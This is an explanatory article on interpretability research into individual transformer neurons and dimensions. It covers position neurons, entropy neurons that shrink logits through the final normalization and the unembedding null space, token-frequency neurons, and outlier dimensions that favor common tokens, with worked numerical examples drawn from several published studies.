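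*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that, if every text begins with a special start token, one layer of attention and MLP is enough to recover absolute position. For example, suppose an attention head gives equal weight to all $t$ tokens so far, and its value is 1 for the start token and 0 for every other token. Its output is $1/t$, which falls with each token. Ignoring normalization, a ReLU neuron with the input $1/t - 1/512.5$ is active on the first 512 positions and inactive afterwards, like the first example above.

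The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. To see what training produces, Voita and colleagues trained two 125-million-parameter models for 300,000 batches each, one with position vectors and one without. They used the standard OPT setup, but with a dataset of 3 billion tokens instead of 180 billion. The model without position vectors still learned many strong position neurons, including two-sided ones that switch at a particular position, but no oscillating neurons.

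The $1/t$ example suggests a reason. A neuron that reads one steadily falling signal can switch on or off only once, so an oscillating neuron needs an input that rises and falls. Learned position vectors could provide it. In *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, Song and Zhong (2023) averaged GPT-2's residual vectors at each position over many texts and found that the averages trace a smooth curve, often a spiral. Projected onto one direction, a spiral rises and falls repeatedly, and a neuron with a threshold could turn that wave into alternating ranges of positions where it is active or silent.

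Training time may matter too. Voita and colleagues compared versions of the ordinary 125-million-parameter model trained for 50,000, 150,000 and 300,000 batches. All three had strong position neurons, but only the one trained longest had oscillating ones. The model without position vectors might therefore have developed oscillating neurons with more training. The comparison between model sizes is uncertain for the same reason, since Voita and colleagues didn't check whether a larger OPT model would develop them with longer training.

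### Position neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the mutual-information test on GPT-2, which also has learned position vectors but uses GELU instead of ReLU. They found a similar variety of patterns, concentrated in layers 0 to 2. Position neurons therefore occur outside OPT, and some are universal, meaning they recur across training runs.

Gurnee and colleagues find it somewhat surprising that GPT-2 has position neurons. The model already learns a separate vector for every position, so training could have put the neurons' output in those vectors directly, with less variation from text to text. They raise the same question about neurons that detect single words, which partly duplicate the token embeddings.

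Before transformers became standard, researchers had already found individual units that track position. *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) ranked units in recurrent translation networks by several methods and measured how much of each unit's variance the token's position explained. Many of the top-ranked units tracked position. Methods that compare single units gave higher ranks to these, while methods that combine several units tended to find information about the current token. The paper suggests that position is simple enough for a few units to represent, whereas information about a word is spread over many.

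### Do these neurons fit the key-value view of MLP blocks?

Researchers often describe an MLP block as a key-value memory. A neuron's input weights are the key, which matches some pattern in the text, and its output vector is the value, which raises the scores of tokens likely to come next. OPT's "weather" neuron fits this description well.

Voita and colleagues argue that neither part of this account describes strong position neurons. These neurons fire at the same positions in an encyclopedia article and in a computer program, so no textual pattern triggers them. Their output vectors also don't seem to favor any meaningful set of tokens.

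The point about the keys is the stronger one, because an early neuron's output vector passes through many more layers before the unembedding, and comparing it directly with the vocabulary may be a poor guide to its eventual effect. One could keep the account by letting a key match position as well as text, since the formula for the MLP block is the same in either case, but "memory of text patterns" would then no longer describe every neuron. Position neurons are a counterexample to the account as a general rule, but they don't show how many other neurons it describes correctly.

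### Models with rotary encoding

The LessWrong post *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs* describes SAE latents that track position in GPT-2 Small. It notes that modern language models no longer use learned absolute position vectors. Many use rotary position encoding (RoPE) instead, which rotates the vectors that attention heads compare by an angle that depends on each token's position. The encoding therefore affects the comparison through the distance between two tokens, and it adds nothing to the residual stream.

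Some dimensions of the residual stream track absolute position. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, averaged residual vectors over 2,000 random strings of 1,000 tokens and looked for dimensions whose values rise or fall steadily along the text. They found such dimensions in most layers of the models they tested, even those with rotary position embeddings, and attributed them mainly to the causal mask. They also asked Mistral-7B to look up one entry in a list of 50. Subtracting a fixed amount from a single dimension at one entry's tokens greatly increased the attention that entry received.

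In *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) traced how positional information forms in versions of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had distinctive average vectors, but by the seventh layer every position had one. In the version with rotary positional encoding, removing these vectors from the first four tokens inside the attention blocks raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 6.06 to 12.28. Removing them from tokens 4 to 256 raised it only to 6.24. In a version without positional encoding, the same two removals raised perplexity from 7.56 to over 1,000 and to 13.36, respectively. However, the first token often has extreme activations that serve other purposes, so part of the increase from removing the first four tokens' vectors may have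 little to do with position.

The positional part of the residual stream seems to be smaller in rotary models. Song and Zhong compared its magnitude with that of the whole stream after subtracting the overall average. The ratio was 0.76 to 0.84 in GPT-2, depending on the dataset, and 0.07 to 0.21 in Llama 2.

These results concern dimensions and whole vectors, not MLP neurons. A neuron in a rotary model could read the positional signal, but none of these studies tests whether any neuron's firing depends mainly on that signal. Gurnee and colleagues analyzed Pythia-160M, which uses rotary encoding, but they present position neurons only for GPT-2. In a gated model, researchers would also have to decide how to count negative activations in the test.

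### Do models need position neurons?

The closest evidence from ablation comes from Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*. They set all the universal neurons in GPT-2 Small to zero, one layer at a time, and measured the change in the model's predictions. Ablating the first layer's universal neurons did far more damage than ablating those in later layers. These include position neurons but also many neurons that detect single words, and they removed both kinds together. They leave separate tests of each family to future work.

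They also report that ablating all the non-universal neurons, about 95% of the total, barely changed the predictions, which makes the experiment harder to interpret. It would be surprising if GPT-2 Small could do without nearly all of its MLP neurons, so this finding needs replication before we can rely much on the comparison.

Neither Voita and colleagues nor Gurnee and colleagues ablated position neurons as a group, so it is unknown whether models depend on them. One could test this in OPT-125M by mean-ablating all ten oscillating neurons at once and comparing the damage with that caused by ablating ten other neurons in the same layer that fire about as often. A small effect would not show that position is unimportant to the model, because the original position vectors would still be in the residual stream.

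## How do entropy neurons change a model's confidence without changing its prediction?

Unlike position neurons, which stand out because of when they fire, entropy neurons stand out because of their weights. The GPT-2 Medium neuron that puzzled Gurnee and colleagues has large weights, but its output vector barely changes the logits. It is in the final layer, so it can't act through a later block either.

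If an entropy neuron had no effect on the output, weight decay would have shrunk its weights during training. The neuron must therefore affect the output in a way that comparing its output vector with the vocabulary doesn't capture.

### From regularization neurons to entropy neurons

In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) had already noticed neurons with large weights and little apparent effect. They built a tool that draws a model's computation as a graph and labels each vector with the token it most favors. In graphs of GPT-2 Medium, some neurons seemed to be active all the time. To check, they ran the model on 100 factual prompts that it completed correctly, such as "The capital of Norway is". In each of the last six layers, at least one of the 4,096 neurons ranked among the layer's 100 most active more than 85% of the time. These neurons had exceptionally large output weights that did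 not strongly favor any particular tokens.

They called these units regularization neurons and suggested that they add a roughly constant bias to the residual stream, but didn't test this by intervening on the neurons. Their prompts were all short factual statements with answers the model knew, so a neuron that looks constant on them might vary a lot on other text. Whether the contribution varies matters because a constant one can't make a model more confident on one token and less confident on the next.

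Gurnee and colleagues found such neurons independently and did intervene. They fixed the activation of their puzzling neuron, 23.945 (neuron 945 in layer 23, counting from zero), at a series of values and recorded the effect on the output. For comparison, they did the same with 20 random neurons from the last two layers, leaving out neurons with very large weights or very low logit variance. Their main measure was the entropy of the output distribution,

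$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

which is zero when the model puts all its probability on one token and highest when all tokens are equally likely. As they raised the activation of neuron 23.945, the denominator in the final LayerNorm grew sharply and the entropy rose, but the rank of the correct token mostly stayed the same. The loss could go up or down, depending on whether the model had been too confident or not confident enough.

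Gurnee and colleagues also found an "anti-entropy" neuron, 22.2882, one layer before neuron 23.945. Raising its activation lowered both the denominator and the entropy. Its output vector points in nearly the opposite direction to that of neuron 23.945 (cosine −0.886). GPT-2 Small has a similar pair with stronger effects. The researchers suggest that the model may maintain one or more directions in the residual stream that represent its overall uncertainty.

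Setting a neuron to a chosen value shows what it can do, but the model may not use it that way on ordinary text. In some cases, raising the entropy neuron's activation lowered the entropy.

### How a longer vector flattens the distribution

Take the final residual vector, with its mean already subtracted, and split it into two perpendicular parts. Let $r$ be the part that the unembedding turns into logits and $n$ the part that the unembedding maps almost to zero. Leaving aside LayerNorm's small constant $\epsilon$ and its learned bias, the denominator $s$ and the logits are

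$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\|r\|^2 + \|n\|^2}{d}}, \qquad \ell \approx \frac{W_U\, r}{s}$$

An entropy neuron writes to a component of the final residual stream that has almost no direct effect on the logits. When the neuron's activation rises, this component usually grows while the rest of the residual stream stays the same. The final LayerNorm then divides the whole residual stream by a larger number, so all the logits shrink by the same factor, which makes the model less confident without changing its top prediction.

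Suppose a model chooses between three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the entropy is 0.83 nats. If an entropy neuron doubles the denominator, the logits become 1, 0.5 and 0. The probabilities are now 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, and the entropy is 1.02 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three tokens. The first token is still the most likely and the third the least likely.

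Shrinking all logits together always has this effect. If one divides the logits by a number $c$, the entropy changes at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{dc} = \frac{\text{Var}_p(\ell)}{c^3}$$

where the variance is over tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. This is never negative, so the entropy rises unless all the logits are equal. Users do the same thing when they raise a model's sampling temperature, as Gurnee and colleagues point out. But a user normally sets one temperature for a whole response, whereas a neuron's activation can differ at every token.

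The formula for $s$ also suggests why the neuron has such large weights. It squares the lengths, so if $n$ starts at zero, adding a short vector hardly changes the denominator. A vector one-tenth as long as $r$ shrinks the logits by only 0.5%, and one half as long shrinks them by 11%. To halve the logits, the neuron has to add a vector about 1.7 times as long as $r$. With ordinary weights and activations, it would barely shrink them.

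If $n$ is already long, a small addition has more effect, and its direction matters too. Suppose $r$ and $n$ both have length 1, so the whole vector has length 1.41. An entropy neuron that adds 0.5 in the direction of $n$ raises the total length to 1.80, which shrinks the logits by 22%. An anti-entropy neuron works by cancelling part of the $n$ already in the stream. If it adds 0.5 in the opposite direction, the total length falls to 1.12 and the logits grow by 26%.

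This may also explain some of the exceptions that Gurnee and colleagues saw, though they didn't test it. If $n$ points away from the entropy neuron's output vector on a particular token, raising the neuron's activation at first shortens the residual stream vector and makes the model more confident.

The ranking of tokens can still change slightly, for two reasons. An entropy neuron's output vector has a small component outside the null space, which affects some tokens more than others. LayerNorm also adds a learned bias after the division, so part of each logit stays fixed while the rest shrinks. LLaMA models use RMSNorm, which has no such bias, so only the first reason applies to them. Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated final-layer neurons in LLaMA2 7B over 4,000 tokens and recorded how often the most likely token changed. For one group of neurons, ablation substantially changed the entropy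 but rarely changed the top token.

"Confidence" here means how concentrated the next-token distribution is. Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge that entropy is only a rough proxy for confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) distinguishes this kind of confidence from what a model expresses when asked how sure it is of an answer.

### The effective null space

The mechanism requires directions in the residual stream that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. It isn't obvious that a trained model would have any, because GPT-2 Small's unembedding maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 logits, which is enough for every direction to affect the output differently.

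To look for such directions, Stolfo and colleagues computed the singular value decomposition of the unembedding, $W_U = U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions $v_i$ in the residual stream, and each has a singular value $\sigma_i$ that gives the length of the logit vector produced by one unit of that direction. For any vector $x$,

$$\|W_U\,x\|^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\,(v_i\cdot x)^2$$

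For example, suppose a neuron adds a vector of length 5 to the normalized stream. If the vector points along a direction with a singular value of 100, each logit changes by about 2.2 on average (root mean square over the vocabulary). If the singular value is 0.1, each changes by about 0.002.

When Stolfo and colleagues sorted the 768 singular values of GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix from largest to smallest, the values dropped sharply to near zero around number 755. The last dozen or so directions therefore form an *effective* null space, meaning that the unembedding maps them to nearly zero rather than exactly zero. Because the researchers center the unembedding first, a direction that raises all logits by the same amount would also count as part of the null space.

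Six entropy neurons in the final layer of GPT-2 Small were identified by their large weight norm and low $\text{LogitVar}(w_{\text{out}})$. All six write almost entirely to the effective null space. This partly follows from the selection method, since an output vector that has little effect on any logit must lie mostly along directions with small singular values. It is more surprising that the model has a distinct set of such directions at all. Training produced them even though they reduce the model's capacity to represent differences between tokens.

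To measure how much of a neuron's output goes into this space, Stolfo and colleagues define

$$\rho_i = \frac{\|V_0^\top w_{\text{out},i}\|}{\|w_{\text{out},i}\|}$$

where $V_0$ contains the $k$ directions with the smallest singular values. A neuron that writes only to the null space has $\rho = 1$. Because $\rho$ is a ratio of lengths, a value of 0.9 means that 81% of the squared weight norm lies in the null space. They use $k = 12$ for GPT-2 Small and $k = 40$ for LLaMA2 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions. An output vector pointing in a random direction would have a $\rho$ of around $\sqrt{k/d}$, or 0.125 in GPT-2 Small and 0.10 in LLaMA2 7B, so values near 1 are far from what chance would produce.

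The boundary of the null space is partly a matter of choice. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, also describe it as starting at a sharp drop in the singular values, but they count 40 directions in GPT-2 Small instead of 12. In each of the four other models they studied, the null space makes up 2.34% of the dimensions (48 of 2,048 or 96 of 4,096), so they seem to have used a fixed proportion rather than locating the boundary separately for each model. A larger $k$ raises every neuron's $\rho$, so values from the two papers aren't directly comparable.

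The mechanism needs only one null direction, so it doesn't explain why GPT-2 Small has about a dozen. Entropy neurons may not be the only reason these directions exist, since earlier work that Stolfo and colleagues cite linked the directions with the smallest singular values to attention sinks.

One possible cause of the unembedding's null space is dropout, a training method that randomly sets some of a network's values to zero so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Stolfo and colleagues expected dropout to encourage redundancy in the residual stream and therefore in the unembedding. They compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differ only in whether training applied dropout to the residual stream. The unembedding matrix generally had lower singular values in the version with dropout, and the gap was largest for about the ten smallest. This is good evidence that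 dropout affects the null space, but it comes from one small model, and they didn't compare how many entropy neurons the two versions had. They also note that models trained without dropout may still have entropy neurons.

### Freezing the normalization

If entropy neurons work through the denominator, ablating one should have much less effect when the denominator can't change. Stolfo and colleagues tested this on 100 sequences of 256 tokens from C4, a large collection of web text. They compared the six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small with 100 randomly chosen neurons.

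For each neuron, they measured the total effect of mean ablation and then the direct effect, for which they replaced the final LayerNorm with a frozen version:

$$\text{LN}_{\text{frozen}}(x^{-i}) = \frac{x^{-i} - m(x^{-i})}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(x) + \epsilon}}\odot\gamma + \beta$$

Everything in the numerator comes from the ablated vector $x^{-i}$, but the variance comes from the original vector $x$.

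For the entropy neurons, but not the random neurons, the total effect on the loss was much larger than the direct effect. In some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. Changes in the denominator therefore cause most of the entropy neurons' effect on the loss.

The small direct effects are unsurprising, because the researchers chose neurons that barely move the logits. The substantial total effects are more informative, because the six neurons could have been useless leftovers from an earlier stage of training, with small effects under both conditions. The experiment also partly answers the first caution from Gurnee and colleagues, because it measures how much the loss changes when a neuron can no longer vary as it normally does on ordinary text. However, it records only the size of that change, not its sign, so it can't establish whether the neurons improve the model's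 confidence.

Stolfo and colleagues then compared $\rho$ with $1 - \text{DE}/\text{TE}$, the share of a neuron's effect that passes through normalization, for every neuron in the final layer. The neurons with the highest $\rho$ also had the highest shares. The researchers prefer the share to the absolute size of the effect through normalization because a neuron with large weights could have a large effect through normalization while also strongly boosting one token.

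The ratio can be high even for a neuron that hardly affects the loss, so it helps to look at the size of the effect as well. The ratio can also be negative, so it isn't strictly a share of the total. This can happen when a neuron's direct effect raises the loss on a token and its effect through normalization lowers it by a similar amount, which leaves a total effect smaller than the direct one.

### Other models

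Stolfo and colleagues repeated the analysis in several other model families, taking the 1% of directions with the smallest singular values as the null space. In every model, they found a group of final-layer neurons that write mostly to this space. The share of these neurons' effect that passes through normalization varied:

| Model | Approximate share of effect through normalization |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 80% |
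| LLaMA2 7B | 80% |
| Phi-2 | 80% |
| Pythia 410M and 1B | 30–40% |
| Gemma 2B | 30–40% |

In Pythia and Gemma, most of these neurons' effect on the loss doesn't depend on the denominator, and "entropy neuron" describes only part of what they do. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that differences in architecture and training are responsible but don't identify which ones. In LLaMA2 7B, a high share of the effect depends on the denominator even though the model uses RMSNorm, so the mechanism doesn't require LayerNorm's mean subtraction.

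Tighidet and colleagues looked for neurons with low logit variance and high $\rho$ in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Phi-1.5, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and found candidate entropy neurons in all five. In Phi-1.5, for example, they selected 12 of the final layer's 8,192 neurons. In Llama-3-8B, the selected neurons had smaller output weights than other neurons, so the researchers dropped large weight norm as a criterion.

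This can be consistent with the argument that only a long vector can change the denominator much, because the vector that a neuron adds to the stream is its activation times its output vector, and a large activation can make up for small weights. In a gated model such as Llama-3-8B, doubling a neuron's input weights $w_{\text{in}}$ and halving its output vector doesn't change what the model computes. The length of the output vector alone is therefore a poor guide to how much the neuron adds. A better criterion would be the typical length of the vector it adds on real text.

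Without that measurement, the Llama-3-8B neurons are less well established as entropy neurons than the ones in GPT-2 Small. Tighidet and colleagues ablated them to study whether the model copies false statements from its prompt, but didn't repeat the experiment with frozen normalization. A neuron with small weights, small activations and a high $\rho$ would have little effect on anything.

Entropy neurons seem to form before a model learns to act as an assistant. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared Llama and Mistral base models with versions that had gone through post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions. The base and post-trained versions had largely the same entropy neurons, so they concluded that these neurons don't explain why the versions differ in confidence. The overlap makes it unlikely that post-training creates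 new entropy neurons, but the same neurons could still be more active in one version than in the other. Ruling that out would require comparing their activations on the same text.

### Why direct logit attribution misses these neurons

Researchers often use direct logit attribution to find which parts of a model are responsible for a prediction. They take the vector that a component adds to the final residual stream, divide it by the normalization denominator the model used on that token, and multiply the result by the unembedding matrix. Apart from constant terms, the contributions of all components add up to the model's logits.

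Direct logit attribution treats the denominator as fixed, although every component affects it. In the three-token example, suppose the logits would be 2, 1 and 0 without the entropy neuron, and the neuron halves them. The method attributes 1, 0.5 and 0 to the rest of the model and nothing to the neuron. These contributions add up to the correct logits, but the neuron looks irrelevant even though it reduced the top probability from 0.67 to 0.51.

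The same approximation can be inaccurate for other components. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested it on the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They compared each head's estimated contribution to the correct token's logit with the change in that logit when they subtracted the head's output and recomputed the normalization. The average error was 49% of the average size of the true change (95% confidence interval: 30% to 66%). (They call the recomputed change the "direct effect", a term Stolfo and colleagues use for the effect with the denominator held fixed.) In a version of GPT-2 Small they fine-tuned to work without normalization, the error was zero. In a similar version of GPT-2 Medium, ablating its three strongest entropy neurons no longer changed the loss.

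The remedy is to ablate the neuron and recompute the normalization, which takes little computation for neurons in the final layer.

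## Which units push predictions towards common or rare tokens?

Entropy neurons make a model less confident by shrinking its logits. If nothing else contributed to the logits, shrinking them to zero would make every token in the vocabulary equally likely. That would be a poor prediction, because a few tokens, such as "the" and the comma, make up much of English text. A model that can't use the context does better by giving each token a probability equal to its frequency in the training data.

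To see why, suppose tokens occur with frequencies $P_{\text{freq}}$ and a model outputs the same distribution $Q$ every time. Its average loss is

$$H(P_{\text{freq}}) + D_{KL}(P_{\text{freq}}\,\|\,Q), \qquad D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_j p_j \ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

where $H$ is entropy and $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. No fixed guess can therefore beat the frequencies themselves. In a language with three tokens that occur 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, guessing the frequencies costs 0.90 nats per token and guessing a third for each costs 1.10.

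Stolfo and colleagues suspected that language models fall back on this default when they are uncertain. They tested this on Pythia 410M, whose training text is public, so they could count how often each token occurs in it. Across 10,000 tokens, the higher the entropy of the model's output, the closer the output was to the token-frequency distribution.

Some of this correlation would appear even in a model with no special mechanism for frequency. An output that puts nearly all its probability on one token leaves almost none for "the" or the comma, so it is far from the token frequency distribution. Flattening that output in almost any way brings it closer. Intervening on individual units gives better evidence.

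### Token-frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons that act along a particular direction in the space of logits. It has one entry for each token $j$ in the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$:

$$v_{\text{freq},j} = \ln p_{\text{freq},j} - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{V}|}\sum_{k}\ln p_{\text{freq},k}$$

In the three-token language, the entries of $v_{\text{freq}}$ are 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. Softmax turns these numbers back into 60%, 30% and 10%, so a model whose logits equal $v_{\text{freq}}$ predicts the overall frequencies. Adding a positive multiple of $v_{\text{freq}}$ to a model's logits shifts its predictions towards common tokens, and subtracting one shifts them towards rare tokens.

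The researchers mean-ablated each neuron in the final layer, which changed the logits from $\ell$ to $\ell^{-i}$. They then undid the part of the change that lay along the frequency direction:

$$\tilde\ell^{-i} = \ell^{-i} + \frac{(\ell - \ell^{-i})\cdot v_{\text{freq}}}{\|v_{\text{freq}}\|^2}\,v_{\text{freq}}$$

If a neuron only added multiples of $v_{\text{freq}}$, this correction would restore the original logits exactly. The neuron's direct effect, measured with the corrected logits, would be zero, and $1 - \text{DE}/\text{TE}$ would be 1. The researchers call a neuron a token-frequency neuron if a substantial share of its effect comes from changing the logits along this direction.

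Pythia 410M has such neurons, and ablating them changed the KL divergence from the frequency distribution about as much as ablating some entropy neurons did. GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B each have a group of neurons with shares of about 0.6. GPT-2's training data isn't public, so its frequencies came from 500 million tokens of a similar web corpus. Some neurons in these two models have clearly negative shares, which means that their effect on the loss grows when the logits along the frequency direction can't change, because their push along that direction partly cancels their other effects.

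In GPT-2 Small, entropy neurons change the distance between the output distribution and the token frequency distribution much more than token-frequency neurons do. Flattening the output distribution reduces that distance by itself, which helps explain the result. LayerNorm's learned bias doesn't shrink with the rest of the logits, so it may also contribute if it favors common tokens, but Stolfo and colleagues don't test this.

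Stolfo and colleagues look most closely at neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M. When this neuron's activation rises, the output moves closer to the frequency distribution. Yet the neuron's output vector has a negative projection on $v_{\text{freq}}$, so it lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. They infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than they occur, and that the neuron corrects this.

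Suppose a model of the three-token language gives the tokens probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, although their frequencies are 60%, 30% and 10%. The KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.105. A neuron that subtracts half of $v_{\text{freq}}$ from the logits changes the probabilities to 71%, 19% and 11%. The divergence falls to 0.037 and the entropy rises from 0.61 to 0.80 nats, so the model's predictions are closer to the token frequencies and less confident.

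The same push can have the opposite result when the model expects a rare token. If the model gives the rare token 80% and the other two tokens 10% each, subtracting half of $v_{\text{freq}}$ raises the rare token to 89%. The entropy falls from 0.64 to 0.42 nats, and the output moves further from the frequency distribution.

This may explain a discrepancy in the paper's results. Stolfo and colleagues also gave Pythia 410M sequences of 100 tokens repeated twice. Neuron 23.417 became more active in the second copy, where the model can predict the next token by looking back. Ablating this neuron on ordinary text makes the model more confident, but capping its activation at its average on the repeated text raised the entropy, so there the neuron had been making the model more confident. They describe the reversal as a sign that different mechanisms of entropy modulation balance each other, but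 don't say what causes it. A fixed push against common tokens would produce both results if the repeated passages often lead the model to expect uncommon tokens. Either way, the neuron's effect on confidence depends on context, and it pushes predictions towards the frequency distribution only on average.

### Outlier dimensions in the last layer

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, found a preference for common tokens in a different kind of unit, single dimensions of the last layer's output. They gave each model the first 100 words of each of 50,000 Wikipedia fragments and had it predict the first token of the next word.

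To select the dimensions, they pooled the values of all dimensions on all fragments and ranked them by absolute size. A dimension counts as an outlier if its median value falls within the top 1% of this ranking, so it must be extreme on at least half of the inputs. At most about 100 of Pythia-12B's 5,120 dimensions could qualify, because the top 1% contains about 2.6 million values and each outlier dimension accounts for at least 25,000 of them. In practice, 36 qualify. Most of the outliers in the last layer are not outliers in earlier layers.

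Macocco and colleagues then set the outlier dimensions to zero in eight models. As a control, they zeroed the same number of random dimensions, which never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, outliers zeroed | Distinct tokens predicted, intact | Distinct tokens predicted, outliers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
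| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| Stable LM 2 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

Zeroing the outliers in the first five models lowers accuracy and makes the predictions more varied, with more rare tokens among them. Macocco and colleagues plotted how often Pythia-12B predicts each token against how often the token occurs, both on logarithmic scales. The fitted slope was 1.35 for the intact model and 0.74 with the outliers zeroed. A slope of 1 would mean that predictions rise in proportion to frequency, so the intact model over-predicts common tokens and the modified model under-predicts them.

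The slope of 1.35 fits what Stolfo and colleagues inferred from neuron 23.417, but it may not be evidence for it, because Macocco and colleagues count only the model's top prediction. That count would overstate common tokens even if every probability were right. For example, a model that correctly gave "the" a 30% chance in many different contexts could have it as the top prediction in all of them.

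The reverse experiment, zeroing everything except the outliers, left Pythia-12B with 195 distinct predictions. It predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 fragments and "a" for another 5,015. Accuracy was 4.7%, compared with less than 0.1% when the researchers kept 36 random dimensions instead. The outlier dimensions therefore act as a crude predictor that picks common words regardless of context. It is sometimes right because "the" and "a" make up 7.5% of the correct answers.

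### How the other dimensions override the outliers

The intact model still has to predict rarer words. One possibility is that the outlier dimensions stop favoring "the" when the context calls for another word. Another is that they always favor "the" and the remaining dimensions outweigh them. Macocco and colleagues distinguished the two by splitting each token's logit into contributions from the set $O$ of outlier dimensions and from all the others:

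$$\ell_j = \sum_{k\in O} W_{U,jk}\,x_k + \sum_{k\notin O} W_{U,jk}\,x_k$$

Pythia-12B has 36 outlier dimensions. When the model predicts a token they favor, they contribute about as much to the token's logit as the other 5,084 dimensions combined. When the model predicts "States", the outliers still add about 5 to the logit of "the", as much as when it predicts "the". This multiplies the odds of "the" by about 150. The outliers add only a little to the logit of "States", but the other dimensions add enough to make it the highest.

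The pattern held for other tokens that the model predicts equally often with and without the outliers. In the other models, the outliers' contributions either favored common tokens or were close to zero. Macocco and colleagues conclude that the outliers act like a constant term favoring common tokens, which the rest of the vector must outweigh when another word fits better.

If this account is right, mean ablation should do much less damage than the zero ablation used in these experiments, because it would leave the constant in place.

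Much of the constant seems to come from fixed weights. In Pythia-12B, 20 of the 39 unusually large entries in the final LayerNorm's bias belong to outlier dimensions, as do 16 of the 52 in its scale. The last MLP block's output matrix also writes strongly to them, and 25 of the 43 dimensions that stand out in its second strongest output direction are outliers. The source differs between models. In Llama-3-8B, the boost seems to come only from the MLP.

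Pythia-12B learned to predict common words before it relied on outlier dimensions. After 500 training steps, it already over-predicted "the", "and" and "of", but it had only one outlier dimension, and zeroing it did not reduce accuracy. At step 4,000 it had 38 outlier dimensions, and zeroing them reduced accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. The reduction grew to 3.3 points at step 16,000 and 5.4 points at step 64,000. So outlier dimensions are one way to store the preference for common tokens, and the model came to depend on them gradually.

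### The exceptions

OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B have outlier dimensions but barely depend on them. The outliers' contributions to the logits of the tokens they favor nearly cancel out. When only its four outliers were kept, OPT-13B predicted "I" for 46,181 of the 50,000 fragments, which Macocco and colleagues think may be the model's default rather than an effect of the outliers. Gemma's six outliers only mildly favor the space character.

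These are also the only two of the eight models that use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Storing output frequencies in a few columns of a shared matrix would also change the model's input vectors, which might make training less likely to produce this solution. Macocco and colleagues list this architectural difference but leave the cause of the exceptions to later work, and two models are too few to determine it.

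Stable LM 2 12B is a different sort of exception, because zeroing its outliers makes its predictions *less* varied. The number of distinct tokens it predicts falls from 8,029 to 1,821, and its accuracy drops by 19 percentage points, more than in any other model. So its outliers matter for accuracy, but they don't push its predictions towards common tokens.

Earlier work by Puccetti and colleagues on BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, reported the opposite of the main result: removing extreme dimensions made BERT predict common tokens more often. Macocco and colleagues point out that this was a qualitative observation on another type of model, with another rule for selecting dimensions. Any of these differences could have affected the result. The preference for common tokens has good support in five of the eight models, but large values alone don't establish that a dimension promotes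 common tokens.

### Rare-token neurons

Liu, Wang and Li study rare tokens in two 2025 papers. In *Emergent Specialization*, they rank the final layer's neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia models by their total effect averaged only over rare tokens from web text, which they call $\Delta\text{loss}$. They count a token as rare if it is a correctly spelled English word in the less frequent half of the vocabulary. *Distributed Specialization* uses a stricter definition. They discard the very rarest tokens, which behaved inconsistently in their tests, and keep the others below the 15th percentile of frequency. A token at the 30th percentile can thus be rare in one paper and common in the other, although the researchers say their results are qualitatively stable across several thresholds.

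Both papers plot the neurons' effects against their ranks on logarithmic scales and describe three regimes. In Pythia 410M, roughly 11% of neurons follow a power law,

$$\log\Delta\text{loss} \approx -\kappa\log(\text{rank}) + \beta$$

which is a straight line on such a plot. The top 1.7% lie above this line, in what the researchers call a plateau, and these are the rare-token neurons. The effects of the remaining 87% fall off faster than the power law predicts. The plateau is absent early in training and develops gradually. In *Distributed Specialization*, the curve for common tokens has no plateau, which the researchers take as evidence that the top neurons specialize in rare tokens.

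The comparison with common tokens is useful but doesn't establish specialization, because the same neurons could be at the top of both curves. Neither paper reports how much the lists overlap. The measure also doesn't capture the direction of the change, so a rare-token neuron can make rare tokens either more or less likely. *Emergent Specialization* therefore divides rare-token neurons into boosting and suppressing neurons.

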